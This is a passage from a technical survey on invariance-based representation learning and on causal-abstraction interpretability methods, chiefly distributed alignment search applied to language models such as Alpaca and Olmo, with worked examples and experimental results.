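The smallest eigenvalue of $F$ measures how much the environments vary the spurious direction they vary least. In this example, $F$ has eigenvalues 4 and 0, and the 0 belongs to the second coordinate. If no eigenvalue is zero, $V_{\text{inv}}$ is the only $k$-dimensional subspace that passes, apart from exact numerical coincidences. Unlike $\gamma$, the eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of axes, which matters in a language model because its features needn't line up with individual coordinates.

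With $E$ environments, $F$ has at most $E - 1$ nonzero eigenvalues, so this condition requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments. For $d = 4{,}096$, that is 4,096 environments if $k = 1$ and 4,087 if $k = 10$. As noted earlier, invariant risk minimisation also requires more environments than spurious dimensions.

With only two environments, a direction passes the test whenever its spurious part is perpendicular to $\mu_1 - \mu_2$, so the comparison eliminates only one of 4,096 dimensions. Recovering the subspace can take fewer environments if the spurious variation has a simpler structure, but a researcher would have to know or assume that structure.

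### How many examples

Suppose that the environments do vary enough. The best achievable squared distance, averaged over datasets, is then of order

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{nE},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples per environment. The numerator counts the ways in which the estimate can be slightly wrong, since each of the $k$ basis vectors can tilt towards each of the $d-k$ directions outside the subspace. A line in a room, for instance, can tilt in two ways. The theorem assumes that the invariance test gets steadily worse as a subspace tilts away from the right one, and doesn't prove this in general.

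This rate treats $\gamma$ as a constant. In the model with $\mu_e$, Zhou and colleagues also derive how the answer depends on $\gamma$. They find a threshold

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{E\gamma^2}.$$

With more than $2n^*$ examples per environment, some estimator achieves a squared error of order $k(d-k)/(nE\gamma^2)$. With fewer than $n^*/2$, every estimator has a worst-case error above a fixed constant, no matter how long it runs. The squared error scales as $1/\gamma^2$ because the statistical evidence against a small tilt grows as $\gamma^2$.

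The following figures are for a layer of 4,096 numbers, two environments and 10,000 examples in each.

| $k$ | $\gamma$ | Squared error, $k(d-k)/(nE\gamma^2)$ | Threshold per environment, $k(d-k)/(E\gamma^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 8,190 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.04 | 20,430 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 8.17 | 81,720 |

The table omits all constants, which depend on the noise and on how correlated the features are, so the ratios between its values are more informative than the values themselves. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples both the error and the threshold. For a single direction, an error of 0.20 corresponds to an estimate about 19 degrees from the correct line, and 0.82 to about 40 degrees. For ten directions, 10,000 examples per environment fall short of the threshold even at $\gamma = 1$.

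Having only two environments also violates the eigenvalue condition behind the threshold, so the table illustrates the scaling but doesn't predict what would happen. The condition is harder to meet than the threshold itself. The threshold applies to the total number of examples, $nE$, so with 4,096 suitably varied environments, $k = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, it would be about one example per environment. In this model, a team labelling 20,000 statements would do better to spread them over as many kinds of statement as possible than to label 10,000 of each of two kinds.

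### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of diversity on synthetic data with four environments and 20 features, usually four of them invariant. They scored methods by the share of invariant features they picked out. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased this share from 0.20, the level expected from picking four features at random, to 1.00. Other changes helped less. Using ten times as many examples raised the share from 0.70 to 1.00, and improving the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold raised it from 0.75 to 0.93.

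They also trained image classifiers on data with known shortcuts: the coloured digits, face photographs in which blond hair correlates with gender (CelebA), and bird photographs in which species correlates with background (Waterbirds). The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as blond men, under low and high diversity.

| Dataset | Standard training (%) | Invariant risk minimisation (%) | Minimising the worst group's loss (%) |
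|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54 → 76 | 61 → 84 | not reported |
| CelebA | 76 → 89 | 82 → 90 | 85 → 91 |
| Waterbirds | 68 → 84 | 74 → 86 | 79 → 87 |

These results support the theory less than they appear to, because less biased data would explain most of the gains. For the faces and birds, the experimenters produced "high diversity" by cutting the strength of the shortcut shared by all environments from 0.9 to 0, which makes any method less likely to rely on the shortcut. Standard training, which doesn't compare environments, gained 13 and 16 points, while invariant risk minimisation gained 8 and 12. On the coloured digits, the two methods gained almost equally.

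The number of examples mattered too. On a version of the coloured digits with $\gamma = 0.4$, invariant risk minimisation with 500 training images scored 10 points lower than a network that saw only grey images. The gap shrank to 2 points with 2,000 training images.

Zhou and colleagues suggest training an ordinary network first and computing the range of each feature's correlation with the label across environments. If the median range is small, they recommend collecting different environments before collecting more data. For the coloured digits, the median was 0.12 under low diversity and 0.45 under high diversity. The check takes little computation, but like $\gamma$, it can miss directions that never vary, because the median can be large even when such directions exist.

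### When the data suffice but the search is slow

Having enough data to determine the answer doesn't guarantee a fast way to compute it. Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if its running time is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Checking every candidate takes exponential time. This was still feasible in the synthetic tests because there are only 4,845 ways to choose four features out of 20. In those tests, exhaustive search matched the accuracy of the best polynomial-time method with up to 27 times fewer examples.

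Zhou and colleagues also construct a family of problems in which, under an assumption, this gap can't be closed. They start with a hypothetical sampler that produces pairs $(Z, Y)$, where $Y$ depends on the vector $Z$ only through one hidden direction $v$ with few nonzero entries. They assume no polynomial-time algorithm can find a vector that overlaps substantially with $v$. They run the sampler separately in each environment and append to $Z$ one spurious number, $W = m_e Y + \text{noise}$, whose coefficient $m_e$ changes with the environment. The invariant subspace is the line along $v$.

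A brute-force search for the invariant line scores each direction by how well it predicts $Y$, minus a penalty if its covariance with $Y$ differs between environments. The correct line scores highest by a clear margin, so a polynomial number of examples is enough to identify it, but a fine enough grid of directions has exponentially many points. Any faster algorithm that came reasonably close to the line would also find most of $v$, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works with only two environments and a sizeable $\gamma$.

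The result depends on that assumption, which is motivated by the *planted clique* problem, where an algorithm has to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Most researchers believe this is hard when the group is small enough, but Zhou and colleagues state that their assumption doesn't follow from it. The result is also worst-case, so it concerns specially built problems, not typical datasets. It doesn't cover the linear-Gaussian model of the sample-size formulas, where averaging the product of $Z$ and $Y$ can reveal the direction directly.

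Another reason to interpret this result cautiously is that the difficulty comes entirely from prediction, not from telling invariant features apart from spurious ones. The spurious number $W$ is easy to detect because its covariance with $Y$ visibly changes. Once a researcher drops $W$, finding $v$ is an ordinary prediction problem with a single environment.

### Testing every subset of variables

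A separate line of work finds difficulty in the invariance itself. It began with invariant causal prediction, a method for named variables that preceded invariant risk minimisation. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) observe that the distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on other variables. Their method tests, for each subset of the variables, whether one linear model with the same coefficients and noise distribution fits every environment. It outputs only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass.

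In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more after interventions on other genes than without them, so the empty subset fails. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, and the subset containing that gene passes.

Because the method takes the intersection, and the true set of direct causes passes with high probability, the output rarely includes anything that isn't a cause. This holds as long as no intervention acts on the target itself and, in the basic version, no hidden variable influences it. The researcher doesn't have to know what each intervention did.

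However, the output is often empty. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four variables, in which $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$, $X_3$ is an effect of $Y$ whose strength differs between two environments, and $X_4$ is irrelevant. All eight subsets without $X_3$ pass, including the empty one, because nothing else changes between the environments. Their intersection is empty, so the method returns no causes. Later methods search instead for the most predictive subset that passes, which here contains $X_1$ and $X_2$.

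Both approaches have to deal with the number of subsets, which is 16 for four variables and about $10^{1233}$ for the 4,096 numbers in a layer.

### Why no shortcut works in general

Gu and colleagues proved that this explosion reflects the difficulty of the problem itself, not just a defect of existing methods. Even when the exact covariances in two environments are known, so that there is no sampling error, it is *NP-hard* to decide whether any subset of the variables has the same nonzero best linear predictor in both. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. That would mean P = NP, which few researchers expect.

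The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about invariance. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$v_1$ or $v_2$ or not $v_3$", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Of the eight ways to assign true or false to a clause's three variables, seven satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one feature for each satisfying assignment of each clause, plus one extra, so nine clauses give 64 features.

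In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated, and the best predictor on any subset gives each chosen feature a coefficient of 1. The covariances in the second environment keep those coefficients optimal only if the subset contains the extra feature, exactly one feature per clause, and no two features that set the same variable to opposite values. A stable subset therefore encodes a solution of the 3SAT problem, and each solution corresponds to exactly one stable subset.

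The translation preserves the number of solutions, so the problem stays hard even when there is at most one stable subset, though this version of the theorem uses a randomised translation. The problem also stays hard if one environment has uncorrelated features, if each feature correlates with only a few others, or if unstable subsets are clearly unstable.

Finding an approximate answer is also hard in general. In the basic construction, a fast method that always came within a relative error of $1/(20d)$ of a stable predictor could be used to solve 3SAT. A refined construction raises this threshold to $d^{-\epsilon}$ for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$. In ordinary sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods may select the wrong variables but still predict reasonably well.

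### Assumptions that make the search fast

The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every input, but fast methods may still exist for inputs with more structure. It also concerns subsets of given variables, whereas a subspace can be spanned by any linear combinations of them. This freedom makes the statistical problem harder, since a vast family of directions passes the invariance test when there are only two environments. But it can make the computation easier, because some forms of invariance become linear equations.

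*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) uses the Gaussian model of the previous section, where the representation is a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features and a class's average representation shifts between environments only because of the spurious ones. The method computes a class's average in each environment, takes the differences between these averages, and keeps the directions perpendicular to all the differences. This takes one standard matrix decomposition, with no risk of getting stuck in a bad local solution. With one class's averages, the method needs one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. Using more classes reduces the number of environments needed, so 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes require only 11.

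The second algorithm of Wang and colleagues compares covariances within a class. It needs only two environments, however many spurious dimensions there are, because the model gives all the spurious features the same noise variance. If that variance differs between the two environments, the difference in covariance reveals every spurious direction at once. This is a strong assumption. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, the spurious noise is the same in every environment, so the comparison would reveal nothing. Wang and colleagues also applied their algorithms to the features of trained networks, where the guarantees no longer hold, and report consistent gains in worst-group accuracy for networks trained in six different ways.

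Gu and colleagues relax the subset problem to a linear regression with a separate penalty on each variable's coefficient. To set a variable's penalty, the method searches all subsets of at most $b$ variables that include it for the one whose best predictor changes least between environments. A variable that belongs to a perfectly stable subset of this size gets no penalty. With $b = 1$, the method checks each variable by itself and finds the right answer if the invariant variables are uncorrelated with one another. With $b = 2$, it checks about 8.4 million subsets of 4,096 variables, which is feasible. A larger $b$ covers more cases but takes longer.

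The strength of the penalty is adjustable. Setting it to zero gives the ordinary regression on pooled data, and setting it high enough gives the invariant predictor, provided the structural assumption holds. With values in between, the predictor still makes some use of unstable variables, which helps if their relation to the target weakens without reversing. Gu and colleagues tested this by predicting the daily returns of two property companies, using the same day's returns of other large American companies and the previous day's returns of all the companies. They trained on two periods of 100 days and tested on four later ones. In the worst test period, the method explained 13% of the variance for one company and 5% for the other. Most of the competing methods did worse than predicting zero every day.

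Another option is to keep the original goal and give up the guarantee of reaching it. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, train a predictor $g$ against one opposing function $f_e$ per environment. Each opponent may use only the variables that $g$ uses, and training adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - g(X))\, f_e(X) - \tfrac{1}{2} f_e(X)^2\big].$$

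The maximum is zero if the errors of $g$ average zero for every setting of those variables, and positive otherwise. The predictor minimises its own loss plus a multiple of these maxima, so it has to drop any variable whose relation to the target differs between environments. An opponent can be a neural network, so it can detect errors that the practical penalty of invariant risk minimisation misses because they cancel on average.

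Two environments can be enough for this method because it only switches given variables on or off. It can't tilt a direction until the difference between the two environments cancels exactly. To avoid trying every subset, the method replaces the switches with random gates that take values between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust them, and that move closer to 0 or 1 during training. This works well in simulations, but the statistical guarantee applies to the best possible solution, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge in their hardness paper.

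Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, do have a guarantee about where gradient descent ends up, for a different version of the problem. A hidden variable influences both the inputs and the target, and its distribution changes in a new environment, for which only unlabelled data are available. In the inputs, it acts along certain directions, which a good subspace should avoid. Let $\Sigma_{\text{old}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ be the matrices of average products of the inputs in the two environments, let the columns of $V$ be a basis of the subspace, and let $\alpha$ be the weights of a linear predictor within it. The method minimises

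$$\text{error on the old data} + \upsilon\|\alpha\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|V^\top(\Sigma_{\text{new}} - \Sigma_{\text{old}})V\big\|_F^2.$$

The last term penalises subspaces in which the inputs vary differently in the new environment. The problem has many local solutions, but Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove that nearly all of them are close to perpendicular to the confounded directions when $\eta$ is large. The exceptions are subspaces that contain a confounded direction almost entirely. The guarantee improves slowly, since halving the bound on the cosine of the angle requires increasing $\eta$ eightfold.

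Their tests on real data are small, with five to 11 input variables. In one, they trained a model to predict the quality of white wine and applied it to red wine, using a seven-dimensional subspace of 11 chemical measurements. The method beat ordinary regression at every setting they tried. On forest fires and bicycle rentals, it did so only at some settings, and too large an $\eta$ can make the predictions worse by discarding useful information.

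The method is tractable partly because its stability test doesn't use the target. This is also its main weakness, as the two-feature example shows. When $a$ changes from 1 to $-1$, the variance of $h_2$ stays at 1.25, so the penalty for using $h_2$ alone is zero. Since $h_2$ predicts better than $h_1$ on the old data, a search for a one-dimensional subspace would choose $h_2$, even though its relation to the target has reversed. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the inputs vary more in the new environment along every confounded direction.

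## Finding a variable by intervention: the price-tag task

The methods of the last two sections learn from data gathered in different environments and don't intervene on the network. An experimenter who can run the network can also overwrite part of its representation and see how the output changes. This tests directly whether the model uses that part. It also gives many more comparisons, because any two inputs can form an experiment, and 1,000 inputs make nearly a million ordered pairs.

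Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability at Scale* with Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They prompt the model to say yes if an item costs between two amounts and no otherwise, then give it the price. With bounds of $1.30 and $8.55, the right answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50.

One algorithm for this task computes two true/false variables:

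- $L$: the price is above the lower bound.
- $U$: the price is below the upper bound.

One algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true. Another finds the midpoint of the two bounds and checks whether the price is close enough to it. Both algorithms are always right, so we can't tell from the model's answers which of them, if either, it follows. We can tell by intervening, because the algorithms have different intermediate variables to overwrite.

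### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to a part of the system, and changing that part must affect the system in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two, then adds the third to their sum. For the input 1, 2, 3, the intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9. Using that 9 as the intermediate sum for 1, 2, 3 changes the algorithm's answer to 9 + 3 = 12. So if some part of the network holds the intermediate sum, copying that part's activations from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3 should make the network answer 12 too.

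This kind of copying is called an *interchange intervention*. The experimenter copies values from the run on a *source* input into the run on a *base* input.

In one example from the price-tag task, the base has bounds of 2.00 and 6.00 and a price of 1.00, so $L$ is false and $U$ is true. The source has bounds of 3.00 and 8.00 and a price of 9.00, so $L$ is true and $U$ is false. The correct answer is no in both cases. Copying $L$ from the source into the base makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs yes. Pairs like this are especially informative because neither run contains a yes that the intervention could carry over.

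### Distributed alignment search

Earlier experiments copied groups of neurons, meaning individual numbers in the representation. This works only if each variable has neurons to itself, and there are too many possible groups to try them all. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a subspace instead. It works as follows:

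1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Draw a base and a source input. Run the algorithm on both, copy the variable from source to base, and record the algorithm's new answer. This counterfactual answer is the training label.
3. Run the network on both inputs and record the representations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen place.
4. Replace the part of $h_b$ that lies in the subspace with the same part of $h_s$, and let the network finish its computation.
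5. Adjust the subspace so that the network gives the counterfactual answer a higher probability. The network's own weights stay frozen.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat over many pairs. If $P$ is the projector onto the subspace, the swap in step 4 is

$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_s + (I - P)\,h_b = h_b + P(h_s - h_b).$$

The method learns a rotation $R$ that gives the representation new axes, and the first $k$ of them span the subspace. When $k = 1$, the subspace is the line along a unit vector $u$, and the swap becomes $h_b + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_b)\,u$. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this one-dimensional version.

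The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues give a tiny network that is easy to work through by hand. It computes "$p$ and $q$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its representation has two numbers,

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

and it answers true if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. Let the base be $p = 0, q = 1$, which gives $h_b = (-0.34, 0.94)$, and let the source be $p = 1, q = 0$, which gives $h_s = (0.94, 0.34)$. The answer to both is false, but copying $p$ from the source into the base should make it true.

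The right subspace for $p$ is the line along $u = (0.94, 0.34)$. The source's position on this line is 1 and the base's is 0, so

$$h_{\text{new}} = (-0.34,\ 0.94) + (1 - 0)(0.94,\ 0.34) = (0.60,\ 1.28).$$

The sum is 1.88 and the network answers true, as predicted. The new vector is the one the network would compute for $p = 1, q = 1$, although neither input had those values.

Swapping along $u$ gives the predicted answer for all 16 combinations of base and source. Swapping the single neuron $h_1$ gives it for 15 of them. It fails only when the same base is paired with the source $p = 1, q = 1$, because the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. A direction that is 20 degrees off can therefore still reach an IIA of 94%.

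### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer network on this task and asked whether it computes "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" as intermediate steps.

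In the first layer, the best subspaces reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. In the third layer, DAS scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, perhaps because the network had already merged the two comparisons into an answer. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs.

The other task was language inference with BERT, an older language model. Each example has two sentences that differ in one word, and the model must judge whether the first implies the second. Talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction, so not playing sitars doesn't imply not playing instruments. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for whether the first of the differing words implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation.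 In layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, IIA was again 1.00. The closest alignment with individual neurons scored 0.51.

Geiger and colleagues then searched inside the two subspaces, which had both passed the original test with scores at or near 1. The one for word implication split almost perfectly into a part for the first word and a part for the second, with an IIA of up to 0.98. It therefore seems to store "taxi" and "car" rather than the relation between them, and copying both words also copies their relation. In the equality network, a similar search for the identity of the first object scored about 0.5, so its subspace appears to hold the relation itself.

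### Price tags in Alpaca

Alpaca answered 85% of the price-tag prompts correctly when the bounds were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart. Wu and colleagues searched seven of its 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They compared four hypotheses and reported the best of three runs at each place.

| Variable copied | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
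|---|---|---|
| Price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both comparisons | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds themselves | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The comparison variables scored at least as high as the model's accuracy on the task. (IIA can exceed that accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model into a state from which it answers better.) Their scores were high around layer 10 just after the price and in the upper layers at the last token, but dropped at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues infer that the model makes the comparisons soon after reading the price and later copies the results to where it produces its answer. At the earlier site, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the IIA for both comparisons from 0.83 to 0.53.

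The low scores for the midpoint and the bounds are evidence only about the places searched. Alpaca has to get the bounds from the earlier part of the prompt, so it presumably represents them there in some form.

Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights, which can't do the task. The IIA still reached 69% at some tokens, slightly more than the 66% from always giving the most common answer, so a score near 70% is weak evidence in this task. The subspaces from the random network dropped to an IIA of 0% in every transfer test, unlike those from Alpaca.

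The transfer tests matter most for the question of whether a signal survives a change of environment. Wu and colleagues kept the learned rotation fixed and changed the prompt in three ways:

- They learned the subspace for $L$ with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars and tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 0.94 before the change and 0.95 after it.
- They put unrelated text in front of the instruction. IIA for both comparisons was 0.83, compared with 0.86 originally.
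- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". IIA was again 0.83, though it fell in the top layers at the last token, where the model has probably begun to prepare a particular word.

The change of bounds rules out a subspace that holds only whether the price is above 5.49 dollars, the lower bound in training. Such a subspace would have done just as well with the training bounds, but it would give the wrong value in the test for a price of 4.00, which is below the training lower bound and above the test one.

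This is good evidence that the subspace tracks its target and that the model uses it, but the changes were fairly mild and the target was easy to define. A model may also compare amounts in a messier way when the task is less uniform. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies DAS to comparisons between quantities that have units, and reports that separate cues from the numbers and the units influence the answer.

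### Learning the size of the subspace

In the original DAS, the researcher has to choose the subspace size $k$. Trying every size in a 4,096-dimensional layer would take 4,096 training runs for each layer and token. Wu and colleagues therefore developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size by gradient descent.

After rotation, it gives every axis $i$ a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the source to mix in. The new value on that axis is $m_i$ times the source's value plus $1 - m_i$ times the base's. For a variable that occupies the first axes up to a boundary $b$,

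$$m_i \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - i}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose $b = 200$. When $\beta = 50$, axis 100 takes 88% of its value from the source, axis 200 takes 50% and axis 300 takes 12%. Because these shares change smoothly with $b$, gradient descent can move the boundary while it learns the rotation. Training gradually lowers $\beta$ towards zero, which sharpens the boundary, and evaluation rounds each $m_i$ to 0 or 1.

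In successful runs on Alpaca, each variable occupied 5 to 10% of the representation, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. In unsuccessful runs, the boundary shrank to zero. A single dimension could represent a true/false variable, so the learned subspaces may well contain unnecessary directions.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes two later variants, one that also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged and one that automates the search over token positions. The paper's own method doesn't require a full algorithm. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA depends only on the algorithm's answer after the swap, so the researcher can just list the possible answers and state how a swap should change them.

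For example, the variable might be the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The base has options labelled X, C, P and A, and its second option is correct, while the source's fourth option is correct. After the swap, the answer to the base should change from C to A. The method gets the source's position from the model's own probabilities, so it needs no answer key. On a standard benchmark, it did about as well as DAS with the same amount of data. On science questions, the resulting subspace followed the model's answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did. This is useful for finding out what a model uses, but the subspace's target is the answer the model will give, which may differ from the truth.

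### Reading the score

A high IIA means that, on the pairs tested, setting the subspace to its value from another input changes the model's output as the algorithm predicts. This is evidence that the model uses the subspace, and some evidence that the subspace responds to the variable, since the copied values come from ordinary runs in which the variable differed. But if another property always changes along with the variable in the tested pairs, the score can't distinguish between them.

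Several hypotheses can also score well on the same model. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies how models choose a pronoun for someone mentioned earlier, such as a technician whom the text calls "they". The model might retrieve the pronoun tied to that person, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a stereotype about technicians. When tested with Boundless DAS on Qwen2.5-7B, all three hypotheses scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every dataset, including datasets built to distinguish them.

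Trinley and colleagues learned more by freezing each rotation and testing it on all the datasets. In Gemma-2-9B, the rotation for recency scored 0.99 on the dataset designed to isolate recency, but 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. Across models, the recency subspace was usually distinct, while those for retrieval and stereotype behaved much alike.

Wu and colleagues hold that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues disagree in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), because IIA compares only outputs, and the model's intermediate variables may still behave differently from the algorithm's. They tested more than 30 measures on ten simulated systems with known explanations, along with deliberately broken versions. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished valid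 explanations from broken ones, and only when they also intervened on the parts of the system that the explanation left out, which standard IIA doesn't do. The next section covers two further problems: subspaces that work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and alignment maps so flexible that any algorithm fits.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The algorithm may be wrong, the search may have been in the wrong place, or gradient descent may have got stuck. The variable may also not lie in a linear subspace. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that all of this work assumes it does.

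### The carry in written addition

One failure shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in multi-digit addition in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its steps. The algorithm is the one taught in school, so the hypothesis seems at least as natural as the one for price tags.

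In 1234 + 1528 = 2762, the ones column gives 12, so a 1 carries into the tens column. If a swap changes this carry to 0, only the tens digit should change, making the answer 2752. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems like this one and used another 256 pairs to choose among layers, positions and training runs. The final test used 64 new pairs and two versions of the model, one from early in its instruction training and the finished one.

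| Result on 64 new pairs | Early version (%) | Finished version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer as predicted (IIA) | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| Target digit changed as predicted | 1.6 | 14.1 |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5 | 90.3 |

The IIA figures correspond to one success in 64 and eight in 64. They aren't directly comparable with those for Alpaca, because guessing is right about half the time on a yes-or-no task and almost never on a four-digit answer. Even so, the intervention clearly failed. The learned subspaces covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swapping them rarely transferred the carry.

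The model contains information about the carry. At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted the carry with 71% accuracy in the early version and 74% in the finished one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the representation along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it along random directions.

Dalton also replaced the whole representation of the eight tokens before the relevant column, in a later layer. This never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts, so the failure may be partly due to the chosen sites or the assumed algorithm, not only the search for a subspace. Dalton suggests that the computation could be spread out or non-linear, but notes that the experiments can't distinguish these possibilities from a poor choice of site or a failure of training. Another possible explanation is that the model can attend to the digits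 and carries in the steps it has already written, which a swap at one token doesn't change. In the finished model, blocking attention to statements about carries affected the later steps more than blocking attention to random ones.

### Sorting inputs by whether the abstraction holds

An intermediate IIA could mean that the hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to distinguish these cases. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, find a candidate subspace with DAS or a similar method, and test pairs of inputs by swapping in both directions. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs pass, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to it.

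In one test, Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$" from three true/false facts about its input. At one site in the middle of the network, the hypothesis that the representation holds the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs that passed were mainly those where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false. For these inputs the final answer always equals $o_3$, so the site could pass while holding only $o_3$. Repeating the procedure for "$o_1$ and $o_2$" revealed the remaining step, and they recovered the whole algorithm starting from the output alone.

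Choosing inputs on which the swaps work necessarily raises the score, so the classifier's results on new inputs are better evidence. In another task, Gemma-2-2B was given a list of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24% of pairs passed, mostly those in which the statement was near the beginning or end. On new prompts, a classifier based on the model's internal features selected a group with an IIA of 98%, compared with 90% for a rule based on position. Someone monitoring the model could use such a classifier to decide when to rely on the subspace.

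A high score within a group can be weak evidence that a subspace holds the variable. Li and colleagues examined a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA on new data was 14.3%, but it scored around 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so a subspace with no effect would also score well. Swaps between cities with different languages test whether the subspace holds the language, and most of those failed.

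### Controls and transfer between contexts

Controls are important because DAS optimises the same quantity that researchers use to judge it. *Perturbation* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers found sizeable effects with DAS even when they trained it towards irrelevant next words. After they corrected for this flexibility, DAS was on average less selective than the difference between two average representations. In one common control, described in *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), researchers train a second intervention on the same pairs with the labels flipped.

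Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, compared learned subspaces with random ones of the same size. Their prompts give an object one colour in reality and another in some other context, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. They looked for the part of Qwen2.5-3B's representation that selects which context's colour the model gives. Swapping along a learned line produced the colour from the painting 88% of the time, but a random line did so 58% of the time. With four learned dimensions the figure was 100%.

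They then trained an eight-dimensional subspace on hypothetical statements ("if things were different, the cup would be green") and applied it unchanged to beliefs, memories, paintings and other contexts. They measured transfer on a scale where 0 is the result for a random subspace and 1 is the result in the training context. Before the experiment, they had decided that a score of 0.7 or higher would count as a shared mechanism. The averages for three models from different families were 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89. Much of the mechanism therefore carries over between kinds of context, though 0.71 barely passes the threshold.

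Steele and colleagues also found that whether the model uses a subspace can depend on which output is measured. They added a rule to the prompt that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained to change the reported colour always changed it but never changed the person the model named. Another subspace, trained to change the person, always did so but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed the person 49% of the time. Testing only the reported colour could therefore turn up a subspace with a perfect score and still miss the one the model uses to apply the rule.

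## When the subspace found is not the one the model uses: the indirect-object task

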